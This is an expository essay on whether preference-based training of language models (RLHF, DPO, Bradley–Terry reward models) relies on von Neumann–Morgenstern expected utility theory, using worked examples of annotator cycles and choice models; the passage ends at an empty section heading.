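# Does preference-based training of language models presuppose expected utility theory? Intransitive and incomplete preferences in reward learning

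## How models are trained on comparisons, and what expected utility theory assumes

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using comparisons between its outputs. A person, called an annotator, or another language model, called an AI judge, looks at two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A separate network learns from many thousands of these choices to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. The best-known form of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

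In expected utility theory, which comes from economics and decision theory, a person choosing between uncertain prospects assigns a number to every possible outcome and picks the prospect with the highest average. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, now called the vNM axioms, chooses this way.

Preference-based training and expected utility theory both end in maximising an average score, which raises the question of whether the training procedure relies on the theorem. This matters because people's preferences may be circular, change with the options presented, or be missing for some pairs of options.

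### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version that later work took as its template. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but did not reliably follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled several responses from their models to each of some 33,000 prompts and asked about 40 contractors to rank them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36.

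A contractor who ranks responses in a list cannot report a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if their answers to pairwise comparisons would have formed one. Cycles can still appear in the data when different people rank the same responses.

Other teams show two responses at a time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", some with an even number of points so that annotators can't declare a tie. Most teams then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. On a scale without ties, an annotator who finds two responses impossible to compare leaves the same kind of record as one with a firm view.

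The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer. To connect its scores to the recorded choices, trainers use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy reflection of some underlying quality. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

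P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Put another way, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), of one response beating the other. Equal scores mean an even chance. A difference of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the higher-scoring response wins two comparisons in three, and a difference of 2.2 means that it wins nine in ten.

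Fitting then amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the network's weights change so as to reduce

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the whole dataset. A comparison to which the reward model gave a probability of 2/3 adds 0.41 to the sum before averaging. One to which it gave only 1/3 adds 1.10.

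This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant can even differ between prompts without changing any choice probability. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a good poem should score higher than a good tax calculation. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

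In the same project, reward models that gave each response a single number predicted annotators' preferences nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for annotators whose data they had learned from and 69.6% of the time for other annotators, while the annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

In the last step the language model itself changes. In this role it goes by the name of the policy: a rule π that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

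E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting distribution π₀ by averaging log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The constant β sets the penalty's weight. Without a constraint like this, the policy can drift towards texts unlike anything in the comparison data, and the reward model's scores for such texts are unreliable.

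This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reward model scores one response 0.69 above another. With β = 1, training doubles the odds of the better response relative to the worse one. With β = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about a thousand. If the penalty is removed, the optimal policy gives the top-scoring response every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this result as "preference collapse", since the output then no longer reflects minority tastes. With the penalty in place, the optimal policy depends on both the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them.

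Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Trainers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. They sample responses, score them, make the high-scoring ones slightly more probable, and repeat.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target by a shorter road. They solve the formula above for the score, which gives r(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the score of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but that difference. Substituting into the earlier loss leaves

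loss = − average of log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

which contains only the policy and its starting point. One can minimise it directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The score has not gone away, though. It is now the scaled logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, and the loss still rests on the Bradley–Terry formula. Whatever that formula takes for granted about people's choices, DPO takes for granted too.

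### Comparisons beside checkable rewards

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, comparisons were central to this stage of training. They are now used alongside another kind of reward, which requires neither comparisons nor a fitted score. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, and the response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

Lambert traces the change through published recipes. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in late 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, reversed this emphasis. It trained at length on checkable reasoning problems, then finished with a stage that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist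 models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. Many of the reasoning runs also drop the KL penalty, because developers consider a checked answer harder to exploit than a fitted score.

Comparison data is still used. According to Lambert, reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF, mainly for tone, style and other qualities that no program can verify. The comparisons now come from AI judges as well as people. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten, while a strong language model can supply one for less than a cent. AI judges also grade responses against rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt, and this produces a number without any comparison. The leading companies' division of work between people and AI judges is not public, so any statement about the current balance relies heavily on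 open models and the judgement of insiders like Lambert.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The basic object of the theorem is the lottery, a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 25% chance of tea and a 75% chance of coffee. A guaranteed cup of tea is also a lottery, with a probability of 1. So is a language model's distribution over possible responses to a prompt, which connects the theory to the training procedure.

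The theorem concerns a person who has preferences between lotteries, and it requires four things of them.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Offered tea or coffee, they may pick either or say they don't mind, but they may not say that the two cannot be compared.
- Transitivity: preferences carry over. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
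- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that odds cease to matter. For the same person, some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good as coffee for certain.
- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to both sides leaves the preference alone. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, the person has a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome. They prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes.

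The proof constructs the utility function, which the drinks can illustrate. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes, with tea best and water worst. Tea gets the value 1 and water the value 0. By continuity, there is some chance of tea, otherwise water, that the person finds just as good as coffee for certain. If that chance is 70%, the utility of coffee is 0.7. Independence allows coffee to be replaced by that 70% gamble wherever it appears in another lottery, and replacing each outcome in this way reduces every lottery to a single chance of tea, otherwise water. The person prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance of tea. An even chance of coffee or water has a utility of 0.35, so this person would give it up for a 40% chance of tea, otherwise water.

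The theorem also holds in reverse. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the average of some fixed function satisfies all four axioms, whatever the function is. The theorem doesn't describe how people think, so a person can satisfy the axioms without having any numbers in mind.

The values 1 and 0 for tea and water were arbitrary. Any two numbers would do if tea got the larger one, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Whichever pair is chosen, coffee's value must lie 70% of the way from water's to tea's. Economists call a utility cardinal when its relative spacing is fixed in this way. An ordinal utility represents only a ranking, so any numbers in the right order will do. For example, 1, 0.7 and 0 represent the ranking "tea, then coffee, then water", and so do 1, 0.01 and 0. But the two sets imply opposite choices about gambles. An even chance of tea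 or water has an expected utility of 0.5 in both, which is worse than coffee in the first set and better than coffee in the second.

The spacing between reward scores is also meaningful, but it reflects how often annotators chose one finished response over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing of their utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose a reward model gives three responses the scores 2, 1 and 0. A trainer who maximises the average score treats a coin toss between the best and worst responses as exactly as good as the middle one for certain, even though annotators never compare gambles.

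### Three consistent annotators and a cycle

Comparison data can differ substantially from the preferences of the individual annotators who supplied it. In a small example, three annotators each rank the same three responses, A, B and C.

| | Ranking, best first | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
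| Annotator 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2 of 3 | B, 2 of 3 | C, 2 of 3 |

If each of them assigns a utility of 1 to their first choice, 0.5 to their second and 0 to their third, and ranks gambles by their average utility, then each satisfies all four axioms. As a group, however, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a win probability of 2/3. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it in voting.

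The Bradley–Terry loss uses the pooled choices. Each entry records a prompt, a winner and a loser, but not who chose, so the same entries could have come from one person with circular preferences who chooses against them a third of the time. No three scores can reproduce these choices exactly, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

The example is extreme. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2, and if they are equal, each is at most 2/3. In a large crowd made up equally of these three types, two people drawn at random would agree on a given pair about 56% of the time. The annotators in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed 72.6% of the time, so a cycle this strong was probably not typical of their data. But that figure is an average over many prompts,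 so there could still be cycles on some of them.

### What "presuppose" could mean

Whether this kind of training presupposes expected utility theory depends on where one looks for the assumption.

It could be an assumption that the annotators who compare responses have preferences satisfying the four axioms. This is a testable psychological claim. A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or who has no view about how some pairs compare, is evidence against it. The preferences of the three annotators in the example satisfy the axioms.

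The assumption could instead be that the fitted scores r(x, y) are someone's utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so that the spacing between them shows which gambles that person would accept. In the example, each of the three annotators has a utility function, but the reward model fits one set of scores to their pooled choices, and it is hard to say whose utilities those scores would be.

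The assumption could also lie in the objective used to train the policy. Without the KL penalty, this objective ranks policies, which are lotteries over responses, by the average of a fixed score. By the reverse half of the theorem, any such ranking satisfies all four axioms, whether the score comes from a reward model fitted to cyclic choices or a program that checks sums. The KL penalty complicates matters because it depends on the policy's whole distribution, not just on individual responses. In this sense, the assumption comes from the designers' decision to judge a policy by its average score, not from the annotators' preferences.

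## The view that preference training rests on expected utility theory

The case for this view starts with the last step of training, where the policy learns to earn a high average score. Maximising an average makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem gives a reason to think they can be. The theorem holds in both directions, so anyone who claims that a higher average score always means a more preferred policy is committed to its four axioms, whether or not they had the theorem in mind.

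Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) spell out this commitment for reinforcement learning in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They restate the vNM theorem to show exactly when expected reward can express a goal. They also point out that earlier proofs that preference-based training has a best policy assumed the preferences came from some underlying reward, and so took the axioms for granted.

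The theorem concerns one person, but training data come from many. Defenders can cite the economist John Harsanyi, who extended the result to groups in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group satisfies the vNM axioms, and that the group's own preferences also satisfy them and treat members alike. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, it must rank lotteries by the sum of its members' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from people with differing tastes, uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify the average of users' utilities as the target for a reward model. It acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities apply to definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's theorem requires preferences over lotteries.

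### A licence with unmet conditions

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF back through economics, psychology and control theory, looking for premises that its users inherited without examining them. In theory, they write, the vNM theorem "gives the designer license to construct such functions", meaning functions that turn human preferences into a single reward. They then list four ways in which practice departs from the theory:

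- Measured preferences may be intransitive, or leave some options uncompared, as the setting grows more complex.
- Developers may infer preferences from signs such as how long someone views a page or whether they repeat a question, without asking how the trained model will later affect those signs.
- Answers may vary with the number of options, the way an interface presents them, and the time or context in which the same person gives them.
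- Accuracy across annotators is fairly low, which may hide differences in their circumstances that the reward model averages away without resolving.

Practitioners carry on, in this account, by presuming that shifts in preference over time and context do not spoil the reward as a target.

Lambert's chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, part of the 2026 textbook, repeats the sentence about the licence. The accompanying lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, says more bluntly that RLHF "leans on" the theorem to justify fitting a single score, and that "essentially none" of the theorem's conditions hold. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions that training reduces to one number. The summary in Manning's edition of *The Nature of Preferences* still describes RLHF as a workable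 tool for the more tractable problems of style and performance.

These reasons do not fully support "essentially none." Intransitive choices violate transitivity, and options that people cannot compare violate completeness, but preferences that drift over time need not violate either axiom. Someone who prefers tea in the morning and coffee in the evening can satisfy all four axioms at each hour. The problem is using labels from the morning to train in the evening. Preferences with many dimensions can also fit a single utility. If a person who cares about accuracy, tone and length has settled views on how much of one is worth how much of another, the theorem supplies one utility that covers all three. Continuity and independence appear in neither list, and ordinary comparison data cannot show whether those two axioms hold because the data contain no gambles.

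### What the theorems about reward prove

A form of this question also arises in reinforcement learning. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which preferences make this true.

They consider an agent that acts over time and so produces a history, a sequence of observations and actions. If someone's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four vNM axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the increase in utility it brings. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before the step. Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the four axioms do not guarantee that one exists.

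Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that placing t before both continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. One can state this purely in terms of gambles. When γ(t) = 1, for example, the person must be indifferent between two coin tosses, one yielding either "t, then A" or B, and the other yielding either "t, then B" or A. The step t is equally likely in both, and the person must not care which continuation it delays. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

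u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h, with the expected value of u ranking all lotteries correctly.

Two earlier papers reached related results. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) adds three axioms to the four vNM axioms. Under the added axioms, actions that the agent could never take do not affect its preferences, preferences between plans agree before and after an action, and events in the very distant future make a vanishing difference. Together the seven axioms imply a reward and a multiplier on future value, both of which depend on the current state and action, and the multiplier may exceed 1. The axioms allow standard reinforcement learning, which uses one fixed discount below 1, but do not require it. In the paper's example, a walker on a cliff can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb, and values staying for ever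 on the low, middle and high paths at 100, 0 and 50. A three-state model with a discount of 0.9 that gives the best behaviour its correct value assigns −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle one, which reverses the walker's preference between them.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) need only one extra axiom, memorylessness, to derive a reward and a positive multiplier for each step. Memorylessness requires that the past never change how someone ranks possible futures. Replacing it with a stronger axiom, additivity, removes the multiplier and makes utility a plain sum of rewards. In each case, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if utility has the corresponding form.

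In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of the paths an agent might take. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task or establishes that none exists. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. Bowling and colleagues show that this example violates their fifth axiom, so it is not evidence against the original four.

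Most of this extra structure is unnecessary when a language model answers a single prompt. As Lambert and colleagues describe, RLHF treats the whole response as one action and scores it once, at the end. That score can depend on any pattern in the text, including whether the end matches the beginning, so individual words don't need a Markov reward. The vNM axioms are still needed, because any representation of preferences over lotteries by expected reward requires them. The results of Pitis, of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and of Bowling and colleagues all build on these axioms.

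The axioms exclude some goals that a developer might have. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity. For example, a developer might want the most entertaining chatbot that offends users in at most 10% of replies. Policy A is dull and never offends. Policy B is entertaining but offends 15% of the time, so the developer prefers A. A third policy tosses a coin for each reply to choose between A and B. It offends 7.5% of the time, which is within the limit, and is more entertaining than A, so the developer prefers it to A. Independence forbids this preference, because mixing a worse policy into A should not improve it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a separate restriction, that a reward can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable and measurable on a common scale. This restriction matters most to critics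 who regard incomplete preferences as the larger problem.

Psychologists have documented many ways in which people break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, and their theorem assumes only that the goal can be expressed rationally. They also allow the goal to belong to a designer instead of the agent. This is a fair defence of an engineer who writes a reward by hand. It is a weaker defence of RLHF, because the reward model learns the goal from annotators' choices, which are themselves behaviour that may break the axioms.

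### A computer-checked proof and learned rewards

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the vNM theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and applies the formalisation to reward models. It treats a reward model as a function that gives each outcome a utility, and defines the model's preferences as comparisons of expected utility. Its central statement about reward models is that if a model fits a sufficient and consistent set of comparisons, its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms.

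Li declares this statement with the keyword "axiom", so Lean accepts it without proof. It would be easy to prove, because its conclusion covers only completeness and transitivity, which hold for any ranking by a number, whatever the data. "Sufficient" means that the dataset contains at least one comparison. "Consistent" carries the comment "no cycles", but the code excludes only direct reversals, where the data contain both A over B and B over A. A dataset with A over B, B over C, and C over A passes. A reward model that gives all three the same score also passes, since the code requires only that the winner of each comparison score at least as high as the loser. The function that should construct a utility from someone's preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

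The formalisation therefore secures the theorem about ideal preferences without connecting it to learned rewards.

### Fitting a score and justifying it

The training procedure does not check the axioms. For the three annotators' cycle, where each win probability is 2/3, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A, B and C have equal scores. The optimal policy then keeps A, B and C in their starting proportions. No step fails, so training can run without expected utility theory.

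An optimal policy can exist even when preferences don't satisfy all four axioms. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent that treats some event as an unacceptable risk. It ranks policies with no chance of the event by expected utility, and places every other policy below them. These preferences violate independence and continuity, so no reward function expresses the agent's goal, yet the researchers prove that such a goal can still have an optimal policy.

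A defender can grant all this and reply that producing a number by some procedure does not yet show that the number represents what people want. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point. They say that the theorem justifies maximising expected utility, but only if the quantity being maximised is a utility in the theorem's sense, and they warn that a reward inferred from someone's behaviour may be inadequate unless that person's preferences satisfy the axioms. The cycle supports their warning, because three equal scores would normally mean that the group is indifferent between the responses, but two in three annotators prefer A to B.

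This is a good reply to anyone who treats a successful fit as proof that the scores are meaningful. It also counts against the claim that the theorem justifies current practice, even if every annotator is rational. Suppose that the first annotator's utilities for A, B and C change from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 1, 0.9 and 0. All three annotators still satisfy every axiom. If their utilities share a common scale, Harsanyi's rule now puts B first, with an average of 0.63 against 0.5 for A and for C. But no annotator's ranking has changed, so the comparisons are the same and the three fitted scores are still equal. The theorems guarantee that the right numbers exist, but fitting scores to these comparisons does not find them, because they depend on choices between gambles that nobody asked the annotators to make.

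Developers mostly justify reward models by their results. According to Lambert and colleagues, the working standard is that a reward model is good when it is good for the downstream task. That standard could hold even if every axiom of expected utility theory failed, but it supports only the more modest claim that training on the score improved the model on whatever someone then tested. Saying more about what the gaps between scores mean requires a theory of noisy choice to explain the choice frequencies that produced them.

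## The view that it rests on a model of noisy choice

The rival account treats a reward model as a statistical model of choices that nobody can predict perfectly. Annotators disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, and the frequency of these disagreements determines the scores. On this view, the training procedure assumes something about how often people choose one response over another, but it doesn't need von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions about how people choose between gambles.

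In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues justified their reward model as a model of noisy choice. They showed contractors pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They turned the answers into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which they described as a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule from psychology. They also compared it to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other and doesn't require expected utility theory.

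### From Thurstone to reward models

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. The impressions scatter around a fixed value in a bell curve, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for ranking items from paired comparisons in 1952. Seven years later the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a general rule of choice that contains it. Each option has a positive weight v, and the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its weight:

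P(A beats B) = v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)]

Writing v as exp(r) turns this into the formula that reward models use. Luce's rule also covers choices among more than two options, where it requires that adding a third option not change the odds between the other two.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the formula assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true score, and an annotator perceives the scores with some personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. If they come from a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model. The two models give similar predictions when win rates are moderate. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C equally often, Bradley–Terry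 implies that A beats C 80.0% of the time, and Thurstone's model implies 80.5%. If both rates are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, so C beats A more than twice as often under Bradley–Terry as under Thurstone's model.

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden built a widely used model of consumer choice on the same formula. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018), a history of economists' earlier attempts, describes work of this kind as quite different from models of decisions under uncertainty, the field the vNM theorem belongs to.

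*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is an example of how practitioners now encounter the model. It lists four assumptions, none of them about lotteries: preferences are transitive, a single number for each option determines them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and choices on different pairs are independent, with no effects from individual annotators. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

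Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is far better. Under this assumption, a clip's chance of winning a comparison never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward.

### The condition for an exact fit

Take three responses, A, B and C, and write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds that A beats B. The Bradley–Terry model sets ℓ(A, B) equal to r(A) − r(B). Adding up the log-odds around the loop gives

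ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the left-hand side the cycle sum. If it is anything other than zero, no scores can reproduce the three win probabilities.

The converse also holds. Suppose that every win probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and that ℓ sums to zero around every loop of three responses. We can give A the score 0 and every other response y the score ℓ(y, A). The scores of any two responses y and z then differ by ℓ(y, A) − ℓ(z, A) = ℓ(y, A) + ℓ(A, z). This equals ℓ(y, z), as in the Bradley–Terry model, because the loop through y, A and z sums to zero. Win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 therefore fit the model for a given prompt exactly when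 every such loop sums to zero.

The three annotators' cycle fails the test. Each response beats the next with probability 2/3, so each log-odds is log 2, and the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. This large failure raises the training loss only slightly. Equal scores, the best available, give a loss of 0.693 per comparison, while predicting the true win probabilities would give 0.637. A developer who watched only the loss could easily attribute the difference to ordinary noise.

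Reward-model datasets often don't allow a direct check. Sun and colleagues note that these datasets typically contain about half as many comparisons as responses, with each response appearing once. Such data contain no loops, so nobody can compute a cycle sum from them. Loops matter for these datasets only because the network treats similar responses alike and so carries evidence from one comparison to the next.

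This makes the fit depend on which responses the network can distinguish. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the same 2/3 cycle. If the network's internal features are the same for A and C, the two get equal scores, and the model predicts that each beats the other half the time, although C wins two times in three. Finer features remove that error, but the model must then fit the whole cycle, which no scores can do. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, richer features reduced the loss from merging responses but increased the loss from inconsistent comparisons, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

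An exact fit need not reflect anyone's preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the winners and losers for a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The score of a response y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer could pair answers from a good model with answers from a poor one and always label the good model's answer the winner. Where the two models' answers overlap, the fit would be perfect, and the score would measure how much more likely the good model is than the poor one to produce a given answer.

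### What weaker conditions allow

Requiring cycle sums to be zero is a much stronger condition than ruling out cycles. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, the scores of A and B differ by 0.69, as do those of B and C, so A must beat C exactly 80% of the time. A rate of 75% would be inconsistent with the model, although the majority would still rank the responses A, B, C.

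Choice theorists therefore also use weaker conditions. Both apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A then beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time, which rules out majority cycles.

| Condition | How often A beats C, if A beats B and B beats C two times in three | What a single score can reproduce |
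|---|---|---|
| Exact Bradley–Terry fit | Exactly 80% | Every win probability |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 66.7% | The favourite in every pair, and which of two responses does better against a third |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | More than 50% | The favourite in every pair |
| None (the majority cycle) | 33.3% | The favourite in two pairs out of three |

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-scoring response does at least as well as a lower-scoring one against every opponent. But under weak stochastic transitivity, A might beat C only 55% of the time while B, which ranks below A, beats C 67% of the time. The higher-scoring response is still the likelier winner of every pair, but the size of the gap between two scores no longer predicts the size of the majority.

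Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to identify the best response only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true score would work. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response wins, and report good results across more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Their argument suits a system that samples several responses and keeps the top one, but it is less convincing for training with a KL penalty, where the gaps between scores also affect the policy.

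### One score with noise, or a mixture of rankings

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models give each response one score and add noise. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, the choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out majority cycles.

Independence alone does not guarantee this. Three dice provide a counterexample. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Every die averages 5 and the rolls are independent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The cycle arises because each die's numbers are spread differently around the average.

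Economists use the term "random utility" for more than a single score with noise. In the general theory, a person chooses according to a whole ranking drawn at random on each occasion. The three annotators form a random utility model in this sense, with a probability of 1/3 for each ranking, and they produce a majority cycle. However, no mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time, because the three win probabilities around a loop cannot add up to more than 2.

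Some recent papers on language models blur the distinction. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, define random utility models as latent scores with independent, identically distributed noise, and state that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition but not under the wider one economists use. Their preferred explanation for intransitive choices, a mixture of several consistent orderings, is itself a random utility model in the wider sense. Dong and colleagues also use the standard random utility model, but they let each annotator have different utilities, so the pooled choices can form cycles. A reader who took the definition from one paper and the data from the other might wrongly conclude that a cycle in pooled choices refutes the idea that each annotator has a utility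 function, when it refutes only the idea that they all share one.

### Comparison with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

| vNM axiom | Nearest condition in the Bradley–Terry model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every pair has a win probability | A forced choice yields one even if the annotator has no view |
| Transitivity | Log-odds sum to zero around every loop | Stricter about frequencies, more lenient about single choices |
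| Continuity | Scores are finite, so no response wins every time | Concerns how often people choose an option, not the odds inside a gamble |
| Independence | None | Annotators never compare lotteries |

The model corresponds only loosely to completeness. A win probability of one half can come from indifference, from an evenly divided group, or from people who cannot compare the two responses and pick at random. Christiano and colleagues let contractors say they could not compare two clips, then left those pairs out of the data used to fit the model.

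For single choices, the vNM transitivity axiom is stricter than the Bradley–Terry model. Strict preferences that form a cycle violate the axiom, but a Bradley–Terry chooser can answer in a cycle by chance. If the three responses have equal scores, a single round of pairwise comparisons produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Only long-run choice frequencies can be evidence against the model, and its requirements for those frequencies are far stricter than the axiom's.

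The vNM independence axiom is about gambles, so comparisons of finished responses can neither satisfy nor violate it. Two other conditions have similar names but do not involve gambles. Luce's "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is a condition on larger menus, and the independence across pairs in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is a statistical assumption about annotators.

A person can therefore satisfy either set of conditions without the other. For example, someone with vNM utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C who never makes a mistake will choose A over B every time. The win probability is then 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so no finite scores fit, even though the preferences satisfy all four axioms.

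In the reverse case, someone chooses between finished responses exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but judges any lottery by its worst possible outcome. This person favours A over B and B over C, but is indifferent between a coin toss over A and C and a coin toss over B and C, since C is the worst outcome of both. Independence requires them to favour the toss that includes A. Even if annotators did compare lotteries, choices that violate independence in this way could still fit the Bradley–Terry model. If each lottery's score is that of its worst outcome and the person chooses by the formula, every cycle sum is still zero.

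### When the recorded choices contain no noise

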